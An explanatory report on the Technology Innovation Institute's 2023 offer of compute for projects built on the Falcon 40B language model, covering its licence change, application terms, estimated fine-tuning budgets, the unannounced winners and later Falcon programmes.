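# The Technology Innovation Institute's 2023 call for proposals for Falcon 40B

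## Why TII offered computing power with Falcon 40B

Falcon 40B is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. It was expensive to build, but the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released it in May 2023 for anyone to download. On the same day, TII opened a call for proposals from researchers and entrepreneurs with ideas for using the model. It offered those with the best ideas "compute", which is processor time for training or running AI models.

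The offer also involved the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the Abu Dhabi government body that oversees TII, and VentureOne, ATRC's commercialisation arm, which was to supply the compute. According to ATRC's *About VentureOne*, VentureOne takes research from TII's centres to market, earns money from the intellectual property, incubates startups and brings in venture capital for them. Most of the public statements about the call came from Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, and Ray Johnson, TII's chief executive at the time.

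The model has about 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which together are called its "weights". TII trained it on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the model's documentation page, TII's *Falcon-40B*, about four-fifths of that text came from web crawls and the rest from books, online conversations, code and technical papers. The training run began in December 2022 and took two months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). TII announced the model in March 2023. It released the weights and called for proposals on 25 May, in a statement that the Abu Dhabi Media Office published.

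Four days later Falcon 40B was first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the American company Hugging Face ranked downloadable models. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) lists the four tests behind the ranking: school science questions, common-sense inference, a broad exam called MMLU, and a test of truthfulness. Falcon came out ahead of Meta's LLaMA, including the version with 65 billion parameters, but its lead depended partly on how MMLU was scored. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives MMLU results under three ways of scoring the same questions. Falcon beat the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA only under the method the leaderboard then used, by 52.7% to 48.8%. Under the exam's original code, it lost by 55.8% to 63.6%.

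The ranking is also long out of date. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that Alibaba's Qwen2 and Meta's Llama 3 took the top places when Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard with harder tests in 2024. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired. But in the last week of May 2023, TII had the top open model on a public ranking, and many developers were wondering what they could do with it.

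### What a free download still costs

Many of them first asked what machine they would need. In the usual format each parameter takes two bytes, so 40 billion parameters fill 80 gigabytes of memory before the model runs, and TII recommended 85 to 100. The best consumer graphics cards of the time had 24. In *Why not add system requirements on the model card?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, someone asked whether a 24-gigabyte card would be enough. A user who had run Falcon on a 48-gigabyte professional card answered that it would not, even with the model compressed. Another user was pleased with the results but could only afford to run the model for a very short time.

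TII described Falcon 40B as a raw model that most users should first fine-tune, which means training it further on a smaller set of data suited to their task. Fine-tuning all 40 billion parameters takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training software has to store extra numbers for each parameter.

The availability of a cheaper way to fine-tune Falcon 40B somewhat weakens the case for a grant. Lambda's *Fine-tuning Falcon LLM 7B/40B* (2023), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, showed that a compressed Falcon 40B would run in about 27 gigabytes of memory. With a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, fine-tuning took about 62 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU. At the speed Lambda measured, a pass through 10,000 training examples would take about two and a half hours, and a small firm could afford to rent a GPU for that long.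 Donated compute makes a real difference for projects that such a firm would have much more trouble paying for, such as dozens of trial runs or long training on a large body of medical or legal text.

### The purpose in TII's own terms

TII gave the cost of hardware as a reason for the offer. Ebtesam Almazrouei directed the AI Cross-Center Unit (AICCU), the TII team that was to assess the proposals. She told Warner (2023), in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, that computing resources on this scale were typically too expensive for developers, and that she expected access to them to speed up discoveries in energy, health care and sustainability. In the launch statement, Johnson called compute the new fuel of innovation, arguing that it shortens training and gets new uses of a model into service sooner.

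Al Bannai put more emphasis on the research and applications that would follow from the model. He said the release would let researchers and entrepreneurs "come up with the most innovative use cases". He described the compute as funding through VentureOne and said it would help to advance "a thriving research ecosystem". In remarks to Reuters that The Express Tribune carried, he said, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI."

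TII stated its commercial aim from the start. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's launch statement, TII wanted the projects to lead to AI products with "commercial viability and societal benefits", and VentureOne would help turn the best projects into products. TII's stated aims therefore included a research ecosystem, new uses and saleable products. These aims come from press releases, which don't explain how those providing the computing power would benefit.

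### What the owner of a free model stands to gain

In *Falcon 40B* (2023), a release of 7 June, TII suggested software that reads medical literature and patient records and gives doctors recommendations. A small firm might win computing power to build this kind of tool.

TII's most direct gain is a working medical application of Falcon that it didn't have to think of, staff or find a hospital for. Because the award is computing power rather than cash, the firm can use it for little except training. TII said it wanted applications, but the advantage of giving computing power instead of cash is an inference.

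In the process, the firm will have produced a derivative of Falcon that contains more medical knowledge than the original. If the firm publishes it, every other user of Falcon can build on it, and TII learns where the original was weak. TII hinted at this aim when it invited people to share their knowledge and "enhance the software" in *Update README.md*, the text of the call that it added to the model's page in June. The claim that TII counted on getting improved models back is an inference.

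Developers who see the medical tool working also have a reason to choose Falcon over LLaMA for their own projects, and the more who do, the more guides, tools and experienced engineers there are to help the next developer. TII stated that it aimed to build an ecosystem. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, an analysis from February 2024, compares the competition between models with older contests over standards, such as VHS against Betamax in video cassettes, whose outcomes it attributes to the strength of the surrounding ecosystem more than to the technology. The analysis also suggests that the Abu Dhabi government could eventually buy what others build on Falcon, because it wants AI that it can run on its own machines, with its data under its own control.

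Talent is a likely gain too. Applicants had to describe their methods and past work, so TII could learn about developers it did not know. According to TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai*, Al Bannai released the Falcon models free of charge because he thought good models would bolster the credibility of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and attract talent. He did not give this reason for the call, but it probably applies there too, since TII quoted Almazrouei as seeking "developers with exceptional intellect and ingenuity".

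Finally, a stake in the medical firm might become worth owning. In the June release, Al Bannai spoke of investing compute in the best proposals and potentially partnering with the most promising developers. TII did not announce that VentureOne would take shares; that is an inference from the word "investment" and from VentureOne's ordinary business.

A national interest underlies the offer. Warner places TII's work within the UAE's effort to move its economy away from oil exports, and the launch statement presented Falcon as a boost to the country's credentials in AI. *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, an article on TII's site, goes further and describes free models as an invitation to other nations to build their digital future on foundations the UAE has laid. A foreign ministry might consider a few compute grants a small expense for that result, though no TII statement about the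 call made this argument.

#### The "Linux of AI"

According to Middle East AI News' *AI71 call for 'Future of AI' proposals*, ATRC's "ultimate ambition" is to win enough support worldwide for Falcon to become the "Linux of AI". Linux is a free operating system that volunteers and rival companies maintain together, and it runs on many of the world's servers. Hakim Hacid of TII has also made the comparison, in an interview with TFiR. These reports date from 2024 and later, so they are better evidence of the later ambition than of TII's aims when it opened the call. Al Bannai was already talking about an ecosystem in May 2023, but a research ecosystem is a much smaller goal than a world standard.

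The comparison is also weaker than it sounds. A programmer who repairs a fault in Linux can send the repair back, and everyone gets it with the next version. A firm that fine-tunes Falcon ends up with a separate model and has no comparably simple way to merge its improvements into the original. Hacid conceded in the same interview that open-source AI is more complicated than ordinary software. Users of a free model can also leave at no cost. An interviewee named Pugh-Jones said in TII's article that support for open-source projects "can shift quickly when something newer or better emerges", which fits Falcon's own fall from the top of the leaderboard. Offering compute for work on Falcon would at least keep a few good teams using it for the length of a project.

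### The first licence and the change to Apache 2.0

The launch statement described Falcon 40B as open source for research and commercial use, but the licence was narrower than that. *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (TII, 2023) was based on Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software. TII had added a good deal to it, and warned in an introductory note that it differed from other "open source" licences.

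Anyone who expected revenue from a use of Falcon had to apply to TII for permission. If TII agreed, it would set a royalty, by default 10% of the annual revenue attributable to Falcon above $1 million. A startup with $3 million of such revenue in a year would have owed $200,000, which is 10% of the $2 million above the threshold. It would have owed the same amount even if it was losing money, because the royalty applied to revenue, not profit. A startup with $900,000 would have owed nothing, but it would still have needed permission and had to report its revenue to TII every year.

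These terms lasted less than a week. TII's *Commit History* (2023), which records changes to the model's files, shows that the licence was added on 26 May and removed on 31 May, six days after the call opened. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII explained the switch to Apache 2.0 as a response to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". It did not specify who had made these demands or what they had asked for.

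| | First licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a product built on Falcon | Only with TII's written permission | No permission needed |
| Royalty | By default 10% of attributable annual revenue above $1 million | None |
| Passing on a modified model | Non-commercial users had to keep the same licence and supply the source, including fine-tuning data | Users may choose terms for their own changes and keep their data private |
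| Credit to TII | A prominent line in any public statement about the modified model | Existing notices must stay in place |

The licence terms that TII dropped are some of the best evidence for its unstated aims. The first licence gave TII a share of other people's revenue, gave the public a right to see non-commercial improvements, and required publicity from everyone. Under Apache 2.0, TII could still hope for the improvements and publicity but could no longer require them. The call for proposals gave it another way to get close to the people building on Falcon, because it could choose whom to support and on what conditions.

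The launch statement already described the compute as investment when TII still planned to collect royalties, so it would be too simple to conclude that TII offered investment to replace them. After TII dropped the royalties, though, a stake in selected firms was one of the few ways left to share directly in what others earned from Falcon 40B. Another was to sell services built on the model. According to the GFCC, ATRC and VentureOne founded the company AI71 to do this.

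The change removed a risk for a startup thinking of applying. In the call's first days, it could have won compute, spent months building a product, and then had to ask TII whether it could sell the product and at what royalty. From 31 May it could sell without asking. A later investor would find no claim by TII on the startup's revenue under the model licence, and the startup could keep a fine-tuned model and its training data private. Rejection also mattered less, because a rejected applicant could rent its own GPUs and build the same product on the same licence terms. An applicant now stood to gain only the compute from the call, and the Apache licence did not govern what VentureOne might want in return.

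The change did not extend to every later Falcon model. TII released the much larger Falcon 180B under a licence of its own. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* criticised this as a break with the open-source standard that Falcon 40B had met. A startup could keep building on Falcon 40B indefinitely, but it would have to check the new terms before moving to Falcon 180B.

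## What applicants had to submit and what the winners were promised

TII announced the call and the prize in a press release on 25 May 2023. In a second release, on 7 June, it told applicants what to put in a proposal and who would read it. Applicants submitted through a page on TII's Falcon website, but no archived copy of the 2023 version is known. TII's *Call for Proposal*, the page it has since used for such offers, advertises a later round for a different model, Falcon 2 11B, and states no terms. The two releases are therefore the best surviving evidence of what TII asked for and promised, although they omit a lot.

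### Who could apply and what they had to send

Almost anyone could apply. TII invited "scientists, researchers, and visionaries" in the launch statement from the Abu Dhabi Media Office. A subheading in ITWeb Africa's version, *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B" Large Language Model* (2023), adds entrepreneurs from small and medium-sized firms. In June TII welcomed submissions from all over the world and from every industry. It didn't ask for a registered company, a university post or minimum experience. TII later referred to "companies and individuals" when it reported a shortlist, so a person without a firm could evidently be shortlisted.

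In May, TII suggested proposals in engineering, healthcare, sustainability and coding. In June it repeated engineering and healthcare and added biotech, finance, customer services and business software. Both lists were only examples, and proposals on other subjects would have been just as eligible.

The June release has the only surviving list of what a proposal should contain. A firm planning a tool to help cancer doctors keep up with research would have had to describe:

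- its research objectives, its methodology and the outcomes it expected
- the potential impact of the project
- how it would use Falcon 40B, and in which domain
- a timeline and an estimate of the compute it needed
- any relevant expertise or previous work

This looks like an application for a research grant. TII didn't ask who would buy the tool, what it would cost or who owned the firm, which is a little surprising because VentureOne was supposed to turn the best projects into products. A university group with no product in mind could have answered every item. It is harder to say whether such a group could have won, because TII offered the compute to "exceptional research proposals" and in the next sentence said it wanted commercially viable solutions.

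TII published its list of submission instructions 13 days after it opened the call. The application page may have carried the same instructions from the start, but if it didn't, the earliest applicants had to guess what to submit.

### How TII planned to choose

Proposals went to AICCU. Almazrouei promised that the unit would give each one a "thorough and meticulous assessment" and said its team of more than 40 AI scientists was ready to examine them. She did not say how many people would read each proposal.

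AI scientists at the institute that built Falcon were well placed to notice a project that the model couldn't handle, or a compute estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten. They were probably less able to judge whether a hospital would buy the cancer tool. TII named no outside reviewers, and it did not say whether VentureOne would have a vote or only supply compute to the projects AICCU picked. TII later mentioned a "final round", so there were at least two stages, but the releases don't describe them.

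### Working out a compute budget

The compute estimate must have been the hardest item on the list for many applicants. TII published no example, so the figures here are our estimate of what a typical project would have needed.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Two of them go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct the parameters afterwards. Suppose the cancer firm wants to fine-tune all 40 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which is roughly 75 million words of medical English:

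6 × (40 × 10⁹ parameters) × (100 × 10⁶ tokens) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

TII trained Falcon on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU that can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format TII used. Real training runs are much slower because moving data takes time. At 40% of the maximum, an A100 performs about 125 trillion operations a second and would need about 192,000 seconds, or 53 hours, to do the job. That is 53 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Training on ten times as much text takes about 530 GPU-hours.

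| Job | Text | Operations | A100 GPU-hours | Cost at an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 53 | $110 to $210 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 530 | $1,100 to $2,100 |
| TII's original training of Falcon 40B | 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | about 550,000 | $1.1 million to $2.2 million |

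The GPU-hours in the last row come from TII's own training run rather than the rule of thumb, so they can help check the estimate. The run used 384 GPUs for two months, all of them A100s according to Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*, a copy of the model's documentation. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) puts the total computation at 2,800 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. That is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, the same figure that the rule of thumb gives. Over 550,000 GPU-hours, this means TII's GPUs ran at about 39% of their maximum speed.

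So 40% is realistic, at least for TII, whose engineers had written their own training software. A small firm using standard tools might get only 20%, and would then need 106 GPU-hours instead of 53.

Budgeting for a single run would also be unwise. Teams usually try several settings before they find one that works, and ten trial runs on 100 million tokens each use as much compute as one run on a billion. Even TII's own training run had nine sudden loss spikes, Almazrouei and colleagues report. Each time, the team went back to a copy saved before the spike and skipped the next billion tokens of text.

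### Why memory can run out first

The job does not fit on one GPU, so you couldn't get the fifty-three GPU-hours by renting a single GPU for a little over two days.

Almazrouei and colleagues count 20 bytes of memory per parameter for training, ten times as much as for running the model. The parameter and its latest computed correction take two bytes each. The software also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of both, because many small corrections would otherwise be lost to rounding. Two running averages of past corrections take another four bytes each. A model with 40 billion parameters therefore needs 800 gigabytes, which fills 20 of the 40-gigabyte A100s that TII used, plus memory for the intermediate results of each calculation.

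The firm would therefore need at least 20 GPUs at once, for less than three hours. TII rented its GPUs from Amazon's cloud service in machines with eight GPUs each, so the firm would need three machines with a fast connection between them. An applicant who asked for "60 GPU-hours" and was given one GPU for 60 hours could not have done the work.

TII's method of reducing the memory mostly helps those who already have a lot of GPUs. In the original run, TII trained 12 copies of the model in parallel, each on different text and spread over 32 GPUs. It split 16 of the 20 bytes per parameter across the copies, so with *n* copies each one needed only 4 + 16/*n* bytes per parameter. With 12 copies that is about 5.3 bytes, or roughly 215 gigabytes per copy, which fits on six GPUs. A firm training a single copy still needs all 20 bytes per parameter.

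The better option for a small firm was the less memory-intensive kind of fine-tuning that Lambda tested, which took 62 gigabytes, less than a twelfth of what full fine-tuning needs. *sagemaker notebook.ipynb*, a worked example for Falcon 40B, explains one such method, QLoRA. It compresses the model to four bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual size, and freezes it. The large overhead of training then applies only to small "adapters", extra sets of numbers attached to the frozen model. A post by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, shows the compressed model loaded across four A10G GPUs, a cheaper type with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

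Processor time falls much less than memory use. Every token still passes through all 40 billion parameters, and the software still traces errors back through them to reach the adapters. It skips only calculating corrections for the frozen parameters, which is about two of the six operations. The 53 GPU-hours fall to roughly 36, not counting the extra work of unpacking compressed numbers, and a single 80-gigabyte GPU can now do the whole job.

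AWS points to a wide range of experiments in which QLoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning. A sensible reviewer at AICCU would have asked any applicant with a large budget why QLoRA wasn't good enough. The applicant could reasonably have answered that they had a very large body of text or a research question about full fine-tuning itself.

### What the releases left out

#### The size of the prize

TII didn't publish the number of winners or how much compute each would get. A firm that needed 50 GPU-hours and one that needed 50,000 could both have concluded from the releases that the offer was meant for them. The smaller award might not have justified the time spent writing a proposal, while the firm that needed more had to worry that an honest estimate of its needs would look absurd against an undisclosed limit. AI71 avoided this problem in a later call by stating the total on offer.

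TII also did not say what hardware VentureOne would provide, or where it would be located. Given the memory figures, 500 GPU-hours on a cluster would be a very different prize from 500 hours on a single card. Location matters too, because a firm training on sensitive data such as patient records may not be allowed to send them to another country.

#### The deadline and the scoring

Neither release gives a closing date. The best evidence is the edit history of the model's Hugging Face page, where TII added a notice about the call on 15 June and removed it on 5 September, in an edit titled *Clean-up README.md (call for proposal has ended)*. The call was therefore open for at least three weeks and at most about fifteen.

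TII published no scoring weights either. In its releases, it praised the "most creative", "most innovative" and "most impactful" ideas, which can be different projects. Software that summarises discharge letters for hospitals, for example, might save many hours without being creative. Applicants had to decide which quality to stress, and those who were rejected had no standard to help them understand the decision.

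#### Ownership and publication

A winner would presumably have signed a separate agreement to get the compute, and that agreement could have added conditions that the Apache licence did not contain. TII published no draft of such an agreement. A startup would want to know that it would own the resulting model outright, because future investors would ask about ownership, while a university researcher would want to know that VentureOne couldn't block a paper to protect a product.

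Applicants had to describe their ideas and methods to an institute whose parent body commercialised AI, and the releases contain no promise of confidentiality. There is no evidence that TII misused anything it received. Still, a cautious firm would have left out the details that made its idea valuable, which would have weakened its proposal.

#### Review for misuse

TII did not mention any check for harmful uses. The Apache licence doesn't restrict what people do with a model, so choosing the winners was one of TII's few chances to refuse to help a dangerous project. By the end of the call, TII had drawn up some rules, but only for the larger Falcon 180B. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), dated September, forbids users of that model from breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods to hurt others, or harassing people. AICCU's scientists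 may well have turned down anything plainly harmful even without a written rule.

The model's documentation warns that Falcon carries stereotypes from the web and recommends taking precautions before using it in a product. A firm building a tool for doctors, for example, would need time and compute to test for these stereotypes, and TII didn't say whether it expected the budget to cover that testing.

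#### Whether "investment" meant shares

The most important missing detail is what "investment" meant. An investor normally gets something back, usually shares, but officials often say they are investing in research when they mean they are paying for it.

VentureOne may not have wanted shares in every winner, because the awards were probably small. Suppose a startup worth $1 million received 10,000 GPU-hours, far more than most fine-tuning projects need. At $2 an hour, the compute would be worth $20,000 and would buy a stake of about 2%, and lawyers' fees could use up a good part of that. An individual on the shortlist might not have had a company to own shares in. A plain grant, with talks about a partnership if the project went well, would make more sense. If the awards were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, a demand for shares would be more plausible.

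A grant requires nothing from a founder beyond the work of applying, while even a small shareholder may get a say in any later sale of the company or a right to see its accounts. Founders who wanted to avoid giving an investor these rights would have had to ask VentureOne directly before accepting the compute.

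## The shortlist, the missing list of winners and the later offers

TII never published how many people applied. On 7 June 2023 it reported "an overwhelming response" from scientists, researchers and small-business owners. A few hundred proposals might have been overwhelming for AICCU's 40 or so scientists. TII also had a reason to make demand sound high, because it was still looking for applicants.

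### Five names that TII kept to itself

The only later news of the call is a short paragraph on TII's web page about Falcon 40B. TII wrote that the call was "in its closing stages" and that "five exceptional companies and individuals" had made the shortlist. It was to announce the winners after a final round.

The page is undated, but TII probably wrote the paragraph in the late summer or autumn of 2023, since the call had closed by early September. A copy of the page saved on 18 January 2026 still had the same text.

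There seems to be no public list of winners. Searches of the web in English and Arabic, and of the acknowledgements in research papers, turn up nobody who received an award. A university group that had trained a model on VentureOne's GPUs would normally have thanked it in the acknowledgements. A startup would have had reason to mention the award too, since the backing of a state body in Abu Dhabi is useful when talking to investors.

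VentureOne may still have given out the compute. A winner might have kept quiet to protect an unfinished product, or its project might have failed. The old text on TII's page is weak evidence either way, because TII often leaves old notices up. In November 2026, for example, the Falcon home page still showed invitations from two years earlier.

The final round may also never have taken place. TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, just as the call was ending, and AICCU, the unit in charge of the assessment, changed leadership soon afterwards. Almazrouei was its acting chief researcher in June 2023, and Hakim Hacid held that post by early 2024. The competition could easily have been dropped during the handover, though there is no direct evidence that it was. TII's silence is some evidence against a completed award, since it had issued press releases about a leaderboard position and a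 change of licence, and five winners would have been bigger news than either.

### What a documented result looks like

The European Union ran a larger competition soon afterwards and published the outcome. It opened the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023, offering startups and small firms money and time on supercomputers to build large AI models. The organisers received 94 proposals, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article from the EU's research news service. They named four winners:

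- Lingua Custodia, a French company that makes language software for the finance sector
- Textgain, a Belgian startup that analyses hate speech
- Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company that works in all 24 official EU languages
- Tilde, a Latvian company that makes translation tools and chatbots for Balto-Slavic languages

The four winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on two supercomputers, LUMI and Leonardo. When more time became available on a third machine, in Barcelona, the organisers gave funding and 800,000 hours to the fifth-ranked applicant, Multiverse Computing of Spain. Even the fifth prize provided more compute than TII had used to train Falcon 40B, though the comparison is rough because the GPUs differ. The EU needed prizes of this size because each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters within a year, whereas TII was asking people to use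 an existing model.

According to CORDIS, the winners also had to share their work, either by publishing what they had learned or by letting others use their models non-commercially on open-source terms. The supercomputer centre LUMI wrote only that the winners "are expected to" do so in its announcement.

When a competition names its winners, other people can check whether they delivered. Someone who doubts that the EU's compute was well used can look for Tilde's model, test it in Latvian and ask whether any business uses it. A firm thinking of entering a similar competition also knows that about one proposal in 19 succeeded, whereas applicants to TII's call never learned even their approximate odds.

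### The offers that followed

TII and its commercial sister company AI71 continued to offer compute to outsiders. The winners' names are easy to find for only one of these later offers.

| Offer | Prize | Published deadline | Published criteria | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Foundation (2024) | Funding and compute, from $300 million pledged by TII | No | No | None found |
| Falcon Ambassador's Program | Compute for projects of three to nine months | No | No | None found |
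| Falcon 2 11B call | Compute, amount not stated | No | No | None found |
| AI71 hackathon (2024) | $20,000 in cash and compute for the top three | Ten-day event | Not in the results release | Three teams |
| AI71 call (2025) | Up to $50,000 of compute in total | Yes | Yes | None found |

#### The Foundation and its ambassadors

TII launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit body for open-source generative AI, in February 2024. According to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (2024), TII committed $300 million to it as a founding member. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 150 million GPU-hours, nearly 19 times what the EU's four main winners shared. But TII gave no timetable for the money, and the pledge doesn't show that TII spent any of it.

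The GFCC, an international organisation that counts TII among its members, gave more detail in *Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI*. The Foundation planned to recruit professors as "ambassadors" and support their work on Falcon with computing resources and funds. Companies could join a consortium to work together on particular problems. The GFCC also mentioned a project with universities in the United States, Canada and China to use Falcon to support DNA sequencing and predict health risks. This is the most specific research connected with the Foundation, but the GFCC named neither the universities nor the researchers, so it is very hard to find out what became of it.

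The consortium is just as hard to trace. TII wrote in *Falcon*, its 2024 entry for a business award, that seven companies from four countries had signed a letter of intent to join, but it did not name them. Companies can usually withdraw from a letter of intent without penalty.

University researchers and other AI practitioners could apply to become ambassadors. TII's *The Falcon Ambassador's Program* promises compute for the best shortlisted submissions, much as the 2023 call did. The limit of three to nine months is a small improvement, because applicants can judge from it roughly how large a project TII had in mind. TII did not publish the amount of compute or the names of any ambassadors it chose.

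#### The call for Falcon 2 11B

TII released Falcon 2 11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 13 May 2024, and AI71 invited proposals for it. TII's page for the call is even less informative than the 2023 releases, since it does not describe what a proposal should contain.

Applicants needed much less help with this model, though. Its parameters take up 22 gigabytes, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Under the earlier assumptions, fine-tuning all of them on 100 million tokens would take about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 53 for Falcon 40B. At 20 bytes per parameter, the job would fit on six of TII's 40-gigabyte GPUs, while Falcon 40B needed 20. A small firm could have paid for this itself, so the prize was probably worth most to people planning a long series of experiments.

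The call was still on the Falcon home page in November 2026, where TII now described it as a call for "Falcon 10B". The page did not mention a result.

#### The hackathon

AI71 did name the winners of its 2024 hackathon, in a release that Zawya carried. Sirocco Ventures, a UAE firm, won $10,000 in cash and compute for Raggenie, a tool that helps businesses build chatbots with very little code. A team called Investiboard won $6,000 for software that helps police and other investigators organise information. EthiSecure.AI received $4,000 for a system that monitors chatbots for risks and breaches of rules.

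Nearly 5,000 people took part, in more than 500 teams from 141 countries, and produced 132 applications. If each application came from a different team, about a quarter of the teams finished one. The teams didn't need their own GPUs because AI71 was using the event to test a service that runs Falcon and charges developers by usage.

Ten days is enough time to build a prototype but not to develop and properly test a medical product, and AI71's release doesn't mention any customers for the winning tools. It does name the projects, so readers can look them up. The hackathon also makes it harder to explain the silence about the 2023 call as a general policy of secrecy, since VentureOne is AI71's parent company and its acting chief executive is quoted in the release.

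#### The $50,000 call

AI71's call in early 2025 came closest to repeating the original offer, and its terms were much clearer. AI71 asked for an abstract of 150 to 250 words, a description of the problem and its financial impact, a plan with milestones, the data for any fine-tuning, a budget and a list of the team. It promised to judge proposals on their use case, technical soundness, innovation and commercial potential. It didn't publish weights for these criteria, but applicants could see that a project with no prospect of making money would be at a disadvantage.

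AI71's $50,000 prize was small. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, it would buy 12,500 to 25,000 hours for all the winners together. If five winners had shared it equally, each would have had $10,000, enough for four to nine full fine-tuning runs of a model the size of Falcon 40B on a billion tokens. That would be useful to a startup, but the EU's fifth-ranked applicant received at least 32 times as many hours as the whole prize would buy.

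AI71 also wanted the competition to bring developers to its new pay-as-you-go platform. Its chief product officer said in a release on Zawya that the competition would help the company meet "exceptional AI talent".

AI71 seems to have extended the deadline. Middle East AI News reported that applications would close on 3 March 2025, while AI71's application page gives 14 March. AI71 gave no reason for the change. The date for announcing the winners stayed at 31 March, which left the judges 17 days instead of 28. A search finds no announcement of the winners on that date or later. AI71 may have told the winners privately, as VentureOne may have done in 2023.

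### Downloads and actual use

TII has usually measured Falcon's success in downloads. The GFCC reported 43 million downloads from Hugging Face by the first quarter of 2024, and TII's award entry that year gave a total of more than 45 million. Falcon 2 contributed only 85,000 of these in its first eight weeks.

These download counts are a poor guide to how many people had built something that worked. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, explains that Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. A test server that fetches Falcon every night adds 365 downloads in a year without serving any users, while a hospital that downloads the model once and runs it for a thousand doctors adds one. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so they are a reasonable way to compare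 the popularity of models, though not to count their users.

To reduce noise in download counts, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For their rankings, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software often fetches old models automatically without using them.

The UAE does not appear in their top ten for 2020 to 2025. Japan, in tenth place, had 0.4% of downloads. The full dataset contains 2.2 billion downloads, so by this count models from the UAE had at most about 10 million, far below 43 million. The age limit can't explain much of the difference, since Falcon 40B was less than a year old when the GFCC gave its figure. If both sources are right, most of the downloads in TII's total were probably repeats by the same users or machines.

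Other models have since become far more popular than Falcon. By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. Their May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes include no Falcon models.

These figures don't include all use of Falcon. Amazon announced in 2025 that developers would be able to add Falcon to their products through pay-as-you-go services, which reduce the need for their own computing power. A firm that does this never downloads the model, and would also have had less reason to enter a competition for compute.

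### Falcon in late 2026

TII is still developing Falcon, but most of its recent models are far smaller than Falcon 40B. TII presented Falcon-H1R 7B and Falcon-H1 Arabic in *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (January 2026). Falcon-H1R 7B has 7 billion parameters and is designed for reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Some other Falcon models have fewer than a billion parameters, and TII built Falcon-E to run on ordinary processors without a GPU.

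Three more models followed in October. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model for the Arabic dialect of the UAE. In an interview with the state news agency WAM, published by Al Bayan as *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Hacid said it was needed because a model could understand the dialect's words without necessarily grasping what the speaker meant. TII's researchers therefore trained Falcon-H1 Arabic further on Emirati material, texts about local culture and synthetic examples. The resulting model outscored every other open model in the comparison, with 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry.

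Of the other two models, Falcon-ASR transcribes speech in Arabic, including the Emirati dialect, and in four European languages. It has only 1.6 billion parameters, but it did better on Emirati speech than a model with 30 billion, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text and tables from images of documents. Hacid suggested that people might one day use such models to deal with government offices in their own dialect, or that clinics might use them to write up patients' notes. He did not name any office or clinic that had adopted them.

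A 7-billion-parameter model fits easily on a consumer graphics card, so many developers no longer face the problem TII gave as a reason for its 2023 offer. Hacid now credits Falcon with showing that advanced AI doesn't necessarily require enormous computing resources.

### Why the 2023 call can't take the credit

All of these developments could have happened without the 2023 call. Falcon 40B's leaderboard position and the end of its royalties are probably enough to explain most of the early downloads. TII's own researchers built the October models. The Falcon Foundation might have grown out of the call, but TII could have started it either to expand a successful call or to have a separate organisation do properly what the call had done badly.

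Suppose a company now sells a Falcon-based tool for hospitals. To credit the call for proposals with the tool, we would need to know that the company was among the winners and used VentureOne's compute to build it. We would also need some reason to think the company couldn't have built it otherwise. That would be easier to show for a large project that needed thousands of GPU-hours than for a small one, because most firms could have paid for a single fine-tuning run themselves. A journalist with the names of the five finalists could settle most of this in a few phone calls.
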